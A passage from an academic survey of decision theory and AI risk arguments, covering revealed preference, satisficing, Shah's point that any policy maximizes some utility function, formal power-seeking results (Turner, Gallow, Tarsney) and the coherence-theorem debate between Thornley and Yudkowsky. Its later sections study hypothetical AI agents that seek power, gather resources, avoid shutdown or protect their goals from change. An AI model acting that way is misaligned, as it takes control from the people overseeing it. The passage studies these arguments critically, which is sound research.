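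James Dreier tried to avoid this dilemma by looking for further preferences instead of justifications. On his proposal, Maurice is rational if he really cares how staying at home relates to the alternative he turned down. One sign would be that he prefers staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering, even though nobody could ever offer him that choice. Mamou objects that this test checks for only one possible explanation. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice, but because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no special feelings about turning down mountaineering, so she fails the test, though her choices make as much sense as his.

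Broome's limit is wrong for prediction, because a forecaster needs to know which differences the agent responds to, whether or not they justify a preference. Anyone who had noticed the pattern of odd and even bowls could predict the next choice, and would predict less accurately if they treated all apples as the same option, as a rational person would.

### Ruling options out

Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and add a norm to the theory. A norm $N$ is a list of pairs $(S, w)$, each meaning that the agent may not choose $w$ from the menu $S$. Let $A_N(S)$ be the options in $S$ that the norm permits. The choices are rational relative to $N$ if there is a relation $R$, where $x \mathrel{R} y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$, such that for every menu $S$,

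$$x \in C(S) \iff x \in A_N(S) \text{ and } x \mathrel{R} y \text{ for every } y \in A_N(S).$$

The agent chooses the best of the permitted options. When there is only one apple, the norm against taking the last one permits the polite guest only to take nothing, so her choice reveals no preference. When there are two apples, the norm permits every option, so taking one reveals that she likes apples. Bossert and Suzumura prove a version of Marcel Richter's theorem in which an option counts as turned down only if the norm permitted it. In a 1997 paper, Sen had likewise described a chooser who sets aside impermissible options and then takes one that no remaining option beats, which doesn't require a complete ranking.

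If we know the norm beforehand, we can still test whether the guest's choices are consistent. A norm against taking the last fruit of any kind doesn't excuse her if she takes an apple from a bowl of two apples and two pears, but would take only a pear from a bowl of three of each. The test is worthless if we have to infer the norm from her behaviour. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on norms, so we could suppose that she follows one that forbids everything except what she chose. If she is also indifferent between all options, that norm fits any choices.

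Bhattacharyya and colleagues raise a different objection, that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't had one for five years might take the last mango, but would never take the last pear. Bossert and Suzumura's agents can't do this if the norm covers both fruits. There is also no natural way to describe Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator as obeying a prohibition. Redescription handles norm-breaking better, because it can account for rudeness by lowering the value of an option. Suppose a mango is worth 10, a pear 4 and nothing 0, and that being the last of its kind lowers a fruit's value by 6. The last mango is then worth 4, so the guest takes it, while the last pear is worth −2, so the guest leaves it.

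Bossert and Suzumura's approach has an advantage over an earlier one by Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner, who built a rule against taking the uniquely best item into the definition of rational choice. That rule suits slices of cake, which everyone ranks by size. But when a bowl holds one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples does nobody a favour by taking the orange if everyone else prefers oranges.

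### How much of Sen's claim survives

Baccelli finds two claims in Sen's paper. The negative claim is that every formal condition on choice has reasonable exceptions. The positive claim is that we can't use any such condition to test rationality without assuming something about the agent's preferences. Baccelli thinks the puzzles support only the positive claim.

Baccelli argues that α holds in each of the puzzles once we define the choices properly. The tea guest's conflict disappears if we wait until she has learned whatever she can from all the menus. The person who fasts has a preference between situations. He would rather have plenty of food to turn down than very little, and his choices between those situations can satisfy α. The polite guests' choices satisfy α if we describe the options as the guests see them. Baccelli acknowledges that his treatment of the tea case assumes that all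 the menus describe a single situation. If each menu describes a separate hypothetical situation, the guest has no reason to apply what she learned from one menu to another.

Baccelli imagines that each chooser has a twin who makes the same choices and starts with the same beliefs, but lacks the relevant concern. The polite guest's twin doesn't care about manners, yet she also refuses an apple when it is the only one and takes one when there are two. Their behaviour is identical, but only the twin's choices are incoherent. We therefore have to know something about an agent's preferences before we can say what its options are.

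The argument for the positive claim is the stronger of the two. Baccelli's defence of α depends on finding the right description. Some description will reconcile α with any behaviour, so the defence means little without independent evidence of how the chooser thinks. He has good grounds for his descriptions of the dinner guests, because the stories include what they were thinking, but an observer with only a record of choices lacks that evidence.

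Bhattacharyya and colleagues reach a similar verdict, although they had themselves shown how to redescribe Sen's cases. Bossert and Suzumura had hoped that their theory would allow standard choice theory and Sen's criticism to coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply that nobody could write down the norm, or choose the right redescription, without already knowing what the agent cares about. They add that an agent who breaks α refutes only the joint hypothesis that the theorist has described the options as the agent sees them and that the agent's choices among options described that way satisfy α. An observer may conclude that the agent is incoherent if the description is complete, but can never be certain that the description is complete. They say it would be just as wrong to assume that some hidden concern must explain every violation.

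Sen (1995) argues in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* that the idea is bizarre, but grants that there are still pragmatic reasons to use consistency conditions. One way to really test an agent against them is to settle on a description of the options after seeing some of its choices, then keep to that description for the rest. The forecast is that the later choices will satisfy α. If they violate it, the forecast was wrong, either because the description was wrong or because the agent was inconsistent.

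### Satisficing

Sen's choosers have particular reasons to care about the menu, or to learn from it. Limited time and attention can also produce menu-dependence. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people usually can't find the best option, so they satisfice, or choose something good enough. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) models a satisficer with a function $f$ that rates each option $x$ and a threshold $\theta(S)$ for each menu $S$. Any option with $f(x) \ge \theta(S)$ is acceptable.

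A satisficer whose threshold never changes can be described as a maximizer. Suppose she accepts any option rated at least 2, and takes the best available when nothing reaches 2. If $f(x)$ is her rating of option $x$, her choices maximize $\min(f(x), 2)$, a utility function that assigns the same value to everything at or above the threshold.

The description fails when the threshold depends on the menu. Tyson gives an example with four options, which we can think of as flats W, X, Y and Z, rated 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

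| Flats available | Threshold | Acceptable flats |
|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 1 | X, Y, Z |
| X, Y, Z | 3 | Z |
| W, X, Y | 1 | X, Y |
| W, X, Z | 3 | Z |
| W, Y, Z | 2 | Y, Z |
| X, Y | 1 | X, Y |
| X, Z | 3 | Z |
| Y, Z | 3 | Z |
| W and one other | Rating of the other | The other |

With all four flats on the list, she notices only that W is worse than the rest. When W drops out, the comparison is easier and she also notices that Z is better than X and Y. So she would accept X from the full list but not from the list without W, although she was never going to take W. This breaks α, and no utility function on the flats fits her choices. X and Z would need equal utility because she accepts either from the full list, but Z would need more because she rejects X once W is gone.

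She still seems competent. The best flat available is always acceptable to her, and she never accepts W. The most she can lose is 2, by taking X when she could have had Z. If comparing four flats thoroughly would take time and effort worth more than that to her, she is right not to bother. She may even rate every flat and compare each rating with a threshold, so a system could compute utilities without choosing among the flats as a maximizer would.

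She may well be maximizing after all, if we count the effort of comparing flats as a drawback. To test this, we would need a separate measure of effort, such as how long she takes. If we inferred how much the effort matters to her from her choices alone, we could always pick values that made those choices consistent with maximizing.

Tyson's model restricts her choices by assuming that if she notices a preference between two flats on a larger menu, she also notices it on any smaller menu containing both. If she accepted only Z from the full list, she couldn't accept X when choosing between X and Z. This assumption is why her choices satisfy β and γ even though they break α. Without it, she could act on unrelated preferences for every menu, and the model would fit any choices.

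Satisficing can't explain all of Sen's cases either. When there is only one apple, the polite guest accepts taking nothing and rejects the apple, so a satisficing model must rate taking nothing higher. When there are two, she accepts the same apple and rejects taking nothing, so the model must rate the apple higher. No threshold produces both results with a single set of ratings. In practice, it is harder to tell the guest from a satisficer, because an observer usually sees one pick from each menu, not all the options the chooser would accept. A satisficer who happened to pick X from the full list, and then Z from just X and Z, would seem to have reversed her preference as the guest did.

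In the classical theory, as Kenneth Arrow observed, an agent's choices between pairs of options determine its choices from every larger menu. Offered two flats at a time, the satisficer takes Z over any other flat, is content with either X or Y, and takes any other flat over W. A utility function that assigns 2 to Z, 1 to both X and Y, and 0 to W fits all these choices. But anyone who tested her only on pairs and relied on that function would wrongly predict that she always takes Z when all four flats are available.

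## Why any behaviour can be described as utility maximization

No utility function over the four flats fits the satisficer's choices, but one would fit if we counted the same flat as a different option on each list. Similar relabelling can make a utility function fit anything a system could do, so critics doubt the informativeness premise, which is the claim that knowing an AI system will be an as-if maximizer helps us predict what it will do.

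### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, gave a simple version of the trick in 2018. Take any policy. For each action $a$ and each history $h$ of observations and actions so far, let

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most any agent can get, so following the policy maximizes $U$, whatever the policy is. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward of 1 for whatever a person does works the same way.

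The construction needs a small change if the agent can end its own run. Suppose the policy switches the machine off at the third step, so that it earns 3 points in total. A machine that stayed on would lose the third point, but if it followed the policy from then on, it would have 4 points by the end of the fifth step. We can fix this by giving the machine 0 points at every step after it first departs from the policy.

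One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Random numbers drive its motors, and if someone draws them in advance, the robot's policy is a list of twitches. The robot maximizes a utility function $U$ that gives 1 for each twitch on the list. If it breaks down, Shah says, its behaviour can be described as maximizing a function that assigned utility 1 to breaking at that exact moment. By contrast, a robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its battery, and a very capable one might gather resources so that nothing could stop it. But as long as neither robot has been interrupted, the same record of twitching could fit both utility functions.

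Adam Bales applies the trick to a trader who seems to violate transitivity. The trader starts with an apple, swaps it for a banana, swaps the banana for a carrot, and swaps the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Bales fits a utility function to these trades by including the time in each outcome. The trader prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. If each improvement is worth more than a penny to the trader, every trade is a good one. The trader ends up with an apple again and three pence less, but we don't call it a mistake when a child pays for a carousel ride that ends where it started.

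Philosophers knew of the problem before Shah. James Dreier argued in *Rational preference* (1996) that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through their behaviour. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday, and Z over X on Wednesday. The Y offered on Monday differs from the Y offered on Tuesday, if only in the day, so the choices need not conflict. Dreier worried that dividing options this finely would trivialize the axioms, so he looked for further preferences that no real choice could reveal, as in Maurice's case. He also thought it misleading to tell people to maximize expected utility, because anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms is already doing so, and anyone else has no utility function to maximize.

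Economists had a similar argument about the claim that all decision-makers maximize something. Boland argued in 1981 that nobody could refute it, because there are infinitely many things a person might be maximizing. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999) reply with an analogy in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*. Suppose someone claims that everyone brought up outside a clinic breathed in, during their first year, some pollutant that makes people completely bald by the age of 25. A single 30-year-old with hair refutes this, even if the list of possible pollutants is endless. The maximization claim can also be false if it means that one complete ranking fits all of an agent's choices from a given set of options. But they conclude that an outside observer could never establish from choices alone whether an agent meets this condition.

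### What follows about goals

Shah's construction applies to the twitching robot, which has no goals in any ordinary sense. So we can't conclude that a system has goals just because some utility function describes its behaviour, even if the system is also intelligent. Shah imagines a machine that predicts the world accurately and knows how to bring about different outcomes, but whose actions don't depend on this knowledge. He agrees that no one would build such a machine, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the axioms.

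He supports the point by imagining a world without chance, where an AI system can foresee every outcome. An argument that capable AI systems are dangerous ought to work there too. But the independence and continuity axioms concern lotteries, so in that world the theorem requires little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. Transitivity means that a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it would be strange if we could infer a threat to humanity from that.

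None of this shows that AI systems will lack goals. Shah thinks people will probably build systems that have them, and he expects a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximizes it to pursue goals most of the time, since the function would have to be fairly simple. He also notes that Omohundro's argument starts with a system that already has goals. The construction does show that inferring goals from consistency requires a further premise about how people build or train the system.

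A reviewer of Shah's argument objected that it was misleading to say that all behaviour can be rationalized as maximizing expected utility, because this holds only with an uninteresting notion of outcome, such as an entire history of the universe. With a sensible notion of outcomes and resources, the reviewer argued, the theory has substantive, falsifiable implications even for a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agreed about the bacterium, replying that when we study a particular system, it is often obvious what counts as a scarce resource, and the theory then has content. He objected to the abstract argument that predicts danger just from the fact that a system is intelligent, without supplying any such details.

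The two positions are compatible. We assume that the bacterium needs food, that food is limited, and that the route it swims doesn't matter in itself. These assumptions make it possible for the bacterium to swim inefficiently.

### Restrictions that give a utility function content

One remedy is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how it came about. This isn't always enough. Suppose Bales's trader goes from an apple and 100p to a banana and 99p, then to a carrot and 98p, then to an apple and 97p. All four states are different, so a function that assigns more utility to having less money fits the trades. To rule out that function, we have to assume that the trader would rather have more money, much as Afriat assumed that buyers prefer more to less. An apple and 100p must then have more utility than an apple and 97p, but the three trades together imply the opposite.

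Restricting utility functions to states also excludes things an agent might reasonably care about. Someone may want to keep a promise, or to avoid being the first to cheat in a repeated game. A trading program could copy a profit-maximizing program's decisions but make no trade whenever that program would break the law. It might still make a lot of money, although its utility function depends on its actions as well as its bank balance. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be restricted to states. Some people think that training removes odd preferences over histories, which would be an additional reason to expect the restriction.

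The opposite mistake is to assign utilities to actions without considering their consequences. In a game theory example from Dasgupta and colleagues, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

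The row player never does worse with Middle than with Bottom, so the column player expects them not to choose Bottom. That makes Right the safest column, and the row player responds with Top, for a payoff of 2. If Middle is removed, the column player prefers Centre, which gives them 10 if the row player chooses Bottom and loses them nothing otherwise. The row player now chooses Bottom, for a payoff of 1. Removing Middle has switched their choice from Top to Bottom, even though both rows were available each time. No utility function on the three rows fits both choices, although the player was maximizing their payoff each time.

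A second remedy is to require the utility function to be short. Shah describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to compress a description of choices. With 100 outcomes, an observer who knew nothing about how the choices were related would have to record 4,950 of them, one for each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes is enough. If the agent satisfies the axioms, 100 numbers determine its choices among all of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes.

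Shah's construction doesn't shorten the description of an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent acts ten times, with two possible actions each time, and sees one of two possible signals after each action. It could face 349,525 histories, so a table of $U$ has 699,050 entries, one for each action after each history, and we can't fill it in until we know the entire policy. In contrast, a function that counts the games a chess program wins can be written in a few words, and it applies even to positions that nobody has seen.

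A short utility function doesn't have to describe a goal. Another of Shah's examples is an agent that always chooses an action beginning with the letter A. A function that gives 1 for every such action is short and would predict the agent's behaviour very well, but the agent isn't trying to bring anything about in the world. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to distinguish agents like this from ones that pursue goals.

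We can also test the utility function in new situations. After watching the robot for an hour, we could assign 1 to every twitch so far, but we couldn't use this to predict the next hour. If we propose instead that the robot wants to twitch as much as possible, we can roll a heavy box towards it. A capable robot with that goal should move out of the way if it can. If it keeps twitching and the box crushes it, either the proposed function was wrong or the robot didn't understand the danger. The test only works if we don't then add a preference for being crushed at that moment.

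That alternative explanation shows that restricting the utility function isn't always enough, because the same choices can fit different combinations of beliefs and preferences, as with the two people betting on the weather. Bales therefore notes that we would also have to constrain an AI system's probabilities, for instance by assuming they roughly match the evidence. He suggests looking for constraints on its utility function in current training methods, or in reasons to expect simple functions. But the argument then loses much of its original appeal, which was that it seemed to let us predict the behaviour of future AI systems without knowing much about them.

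### Predicting power-seeking without knowing the goal

Some researchers have tried to keep part of that appeal by making assumptions about what an agent's utility function ranges over, but treating its particular goals as random. They are testing instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things like survival and resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of goals.

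Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

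The best-known formal results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They assume a world with finitely many states and a reward function that gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning one that collects as much reward as possible, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state $s$ as

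$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from $s$ onwards. The formula leaves out the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer affect, averages over possible reward functions $R$, and rescales the total to a reward per step. Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

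Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, "most" reward functions make it optimal to seek power. Here "most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions make the option with more power optimal. Say an agent can go left, which shuts it down for good, or right, which lets it settle in any of three other states. If only the long run matters, it will head for the state with the highest reward. This is the shutdown state in a quarter of the shuffles, so going right is optimal in the other three quarters. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove a bound of three quarters for a small example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), and suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

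These results depend on attaching rewards to states. For example, suppose a machine presses one of two buttons, three times in a row. Pressing the left button first turns it off for good. Pressing the right button first keeps it on, and the next two presses take it to one of four other end states. If we assign utilities to the five end states and shuffle them, being off is the best outcome a fifth of the time. If we instead assign utilities to the eight possible sequences of presses, including presses that do nothing because the machine is off, half of the shuffles favour turning off immediately, because four of the sequences start with the left button. The machine maximizes a random utility function in both cases, but its chance of staying on is 80% in the first and 50% in the second.

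In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow allows an agent to care about anything that differs between possible worlds, including its own choices. He assumes that we expect every world to satisfy the agent's desires equally well, that our uncertainty about each world is symmetric around that common value, and that how much the agent likes some worlds is no evidence of how much it likes the others. Under these assumptions, if the agent makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, its desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one act is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone.

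Gallow does find some biases. With three or more options, and desires that follow the same normal distribution for every world, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$, where $P(W)$ is the probability that the act leads to world $W$. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an act that is equally likely to lead to either of two worlds. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring technology or resources generally leaves less to chance.

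In a sequence of choices, the agent tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. If we draw its utilities for the three resulting worlds from the same distribution, changing its desires leads to the best world only a third of the time. For the same reason, the agent tends to prefer acts that could give it more choices later.

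A bias towards options that lead to more choices is different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, random desires make the agent more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow concludes that the biases he identifies give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that a superintelligent machine would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

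Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he doubts Yudkowsky's argument that optimization would make it do so. The agent's utility function assigns a utility to each of the three or more final outcomes of a decision tree. He also assumes that shuffling the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely the utility function is, that no range of utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all the outcomes.

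Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Real choices rarely meet these conditions, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another.

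Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power predicts which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, two positions might each have ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/12, and the other nine have 1/12 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest has an expected utility of 1/9 in the first and 3/12 in the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney's assumptions don't specify that.

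Claims about convergence on power-seeking are more informative about an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected utility maximizer would want to be in that position, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to risk or give up too much to get there. If AI systems will instead live among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, Tarsney thinks that convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and says that they could have values that make them uninterested in power.

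## Money pumps and the theorems called coherence theorems

Results such as Tarsney's concern whether an agent that already maximizes expected utility will seek power. The exploitability premise is meant to explain why an advanced AI system would be such an agent. According to that premise, anyone who violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is open to a money pump. Writers on AI have often supported it by citing "coherence theorems", a loose name for several results in decision theory and statistics.

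### A penny for each trade

The simplest money pump works on an agent with circular preferences. Suppose it prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It starts with an apple. A trader offers to swap the apple for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for the apple, charging a penny each time. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with its apple and three pence less, and the trader can begin again. In the first published example, from 1955, a university dean collects a bribe each time a new professor swaps one job offer for another.

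The trader relies on the agent being willing to pay something for what it prefers. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends this assumption in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, however small. The payment can be money or anything else that makes an outcome worse in one respect the agent cares about and leaves the rest unchanged.

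The pump also relies on the agent treating each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the agent knows about all three offers and works backwards from the end. If it held the banana, it would pay for the apple, so accepting the second offer would leave it with an apple and three pence less. It would rather have a cherry and one penny less, so it would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between keeping the apple and paying a penny for a cherry. The agent prefers the cherry, so it buys it and stops trading.

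An exploiter who knows more than the agent can cheat anyone, however rational. Gustafsson therefore counts a money pump as a sign of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance. In 2020 he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that meets this condition, in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The agent has the apple, and knows that it will get the following offers, in order, until it accepts one:

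1. Pay a penny to keep the apple and end the trading.
2. Swap the apple for a banana.
3. Swap the apple for a cherry.

If the agent reached the last offer, it would take the cherry. The second offer is therefore a choice between a banana and a cherry, and it would take the banana. The first offer is then a choice between a banana and an apple and a penny less, so the agent pays the penny. It could have kept the apple without paying by refusing all three offers.

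An older pump for agents with foresight assumed that the agent would still expect to choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which is hard to justify. The new pump doesn't need this assumption. If the agent could reach the third offer without a mistake, it would expect to take the cherry there, so refusing the banana earlier would have been a mistake, which is a contradiction. It follows that the agent should take the banana if it gets that far, and that refusing to pay the penny is a mistake too. If adding or subtracting a little money never changes which fruit the agent prefers, the exploiter can also lengthen the series of offers until the agent pays over $1 million to keep its apple.

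The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a way out called self-regulation. A self-regulating agent looks at all the plans open to it and, where it can, avoids any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from that full list. An apple with a penny less is worse than an apple, so the agent refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers with a pump that uses chance. A fair draw will give the agent an apple, a banana or a cherry, and a trader will then offer to swap that fruit for one the agent prefers, for two pence. The agent would accept in every case, swapping an apple for a cherry, a banana for an apple, or a cherry for a banana. It would still have a one in three chance of each fruit but would be two pence poorer, so it pays a penny before the draw to be rid of the trader. Self-regulation doesn't forbid this, because the agent expects to lose money whether it pays now or waits.

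Some critics say that the reasoning behind money pumps would also make it irrational just to want more money. In one example, each offer in an endless series pays more than the last, but anyone who accepts them all must return the money and pay a fee. Someone who just wants more money seems to have a reason to accept each offer, but would lose money by accepting them all. Gustafsson replies that anyone who expected to accept all the later offers would refuse the first, so rationality can't require accepting them all. He only sketches what the person should do instead.

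### What the pump holds fixed

The exploiter also needs the options to stay the same from one trade to the next. Bales's trader valued a carrot over a banana at one time and an apple over a carrot at another, and so paid three pence for a series of improvements. Gustafsson stipulates that the agent's preferences don't change during the trades, and treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule for when outcomes are the same is similar to Broome's principle, and has the same drawback for anyone trying to predict what an AI system will do.

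Another assumption, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about, so past choices and plans don't matter. An agent holding a banana, for example, compares it with the apple on offer and ignores that it had an apple earlier.

Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational, but he doesn't claim that they are likely to harm anyone. He argues that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so preferences that would force an agent into an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational even if that situation never arises. A forecast about AI systems can't use this argument, because the forecast depends on whether real systems face such situations.

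### What the cited theorems establish

The money pumps so far concern only cycles. To conclude that an unexploitable agent must be an as-if maximizer, we need a result that covers every way of failing to be one. Writers on AI have cited these:

| Result | What it assumes | What it establishes | Does it involve sure losses or dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | The agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function | No |
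| Savage's theorem | Preferences over acts satisfy a longer list of axioms, including completeness and transitivity | The agent ranks acts by expected utility, for some probabilities and some utility function | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences over propositions are complete and transitive, and satisfy further axioms | The agent ranks each proposition by the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by some probabilities | No |
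| Dutch book argument for probabilities | The agent bets at odds that match its degrees of belief | Some set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if those degrees of belief break the laws of probability | Yes, but it restricts only beliefs |
| Dutch book argument for updating | The agent bets as above, before and after learning something | Some set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if the agent departs from the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence | Yes, but it restricts only beliefs |
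| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief satisfy certain conditions of consistency | The degrees of belief can be rescaled into probabilities | No |
| Complete class theorem | Each policy has a numerical utility in every possible circumstance | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstance | Yes, but it takes complete and transitive preferences for granted |

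The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are representation theorems, which begin with axioms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents computer-checked proofs of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and explains the transitivity axiom by noting that cyclic preferences expose an agent to money pumps. The money-pump argument is a reason to accept the axiom, but the theorem holds without that argument.

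Savage's theorem differs mainly in not giving the agent its probabilities. An act, such as leaving the umbrella at home, leads to an outcome $x(w)$ in each state of the world $w$. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, it ranks acts by

$$U(x) = \sum_{w} p(w)\,u(x(w)),$$

where the probabilities $p$ and the utilities $u$ both come from the preferences. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains, this depends on assuming that the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. The person who valued money more in the rain, when they would want a taxi, breaks that assumption unless we redescribe the prizes.

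A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. They would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. Buying both costs £1.20 and pays out £1. Someone whose probabilities add up correctly avoids this loss but could still prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples.

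The complete class theorem, which grew out of Abraham Wald's work in statistics, comes closest to supporting the argument. Suppose there are two possible circumstances and three policies. The first policy has a utility of 10 in one circumstance and 0 in the other, the second has 0 and 10, and the third has 4 in both. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives an expected utility of 5 in either circumstance, so it dominates the third. The third policy also fails to maximize expected utility whatever the probabilities, because one of the other two always has an expected utility of at least 5. If the third policy had a utility of 6 in both circumstances, nothing would dominate it, and it would maximize expected utility when the circumstances were equally likely. The theorem generalizes this link between avoiding domination and maximizing expected utility. But it takes the utilities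 as given, and only an agent with complete and transitive preferences has them.

### Thornley's thesis and the replies

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed these results and concluded that there are no coherence theorems. He meant that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The representation theorems and Cox's theorem don't mention dominated strategies, Dutch book arguments restrict beliefs but not preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes much of what it would need to prove.

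Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro's attempt in 2007 to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. Omohundro left out completeness and continuity, and treated an absence of cycles as transitivity. For choices involving lotteries, he simplified a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green, who had assumed every axiom except independence. Thornley accepted that Gustafsson's book contains money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but pointed out that, unlike theorems, these arguments have debatable premises. They are also meant to show that rational agents *should* satisfy the axioms, whereas the forecast is that advanced AI *will* satisfy them.

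Yudkowsky replied that Thornley had failed to distinguish representation theorems from coherence theorems, and offered arguments for transitivity and completeness. The argument for transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for each trade around the cycle. The argument for completeness is that an agent that can't compare two goods has no reason to object if someone swaps them, so an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle. Yudkowsky concluded that these arguments and the complete class theorem together give at least one coherence theorem.

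Thornley answered that the penny trades rule out only cyclic preferences, not all intransitive ones. An agent might prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry, but have a preferential gap between the apple and the cherry. This violates transitivity, which requires it to prefer the apple to the cherry, but its preferences don't form a cycle. On completeness, Thornley argued that an agent with preferential gaps can follow a rule that protects it from every such swap.

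Others tried to exploit the agent in Thornley's example. One suggestion was to let it choose between the apple and the cherry. Because it has no preference between them, it should sometimes take the cherry, then pay a penny for the banana and another for the apple. It would end up two pence worse off than if it had taken the apple immediately. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would know that taking the cherry leads to an apple and two pence less, so it would take the apple. He did concede that the agent can lose money if it is indifferent between the apple and the cherry. If it starts with the cherry, it will pay a penny for the banana and a penny for the apple, then accept a penny to take the cherry back, losing a penny overall.

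Yudkowsky wanted an example of behaviour that was incoherent yet undominated, not just an argument about representation. He suggested that a rock avoids domination only because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock does not violate expected utility theory, since we can describe it as indifferent between everything. His own example was an agent with a gap in its preferences.

Thornley is right about the complete class theorem. It assumes complete and transitive preferences, and Yudkowsky's two additions don't establish them. The addition about completeness just assumes that an agent with a gap in its preferences will accept every swap. But it was reasonable for Yudkowsky to ask for behaviour, because the argument is supposed to predict behaviour. Thornley's example was a list of preferences, and we can't tell whether the agent loses anything until we know how it chooses when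 it has a gap.

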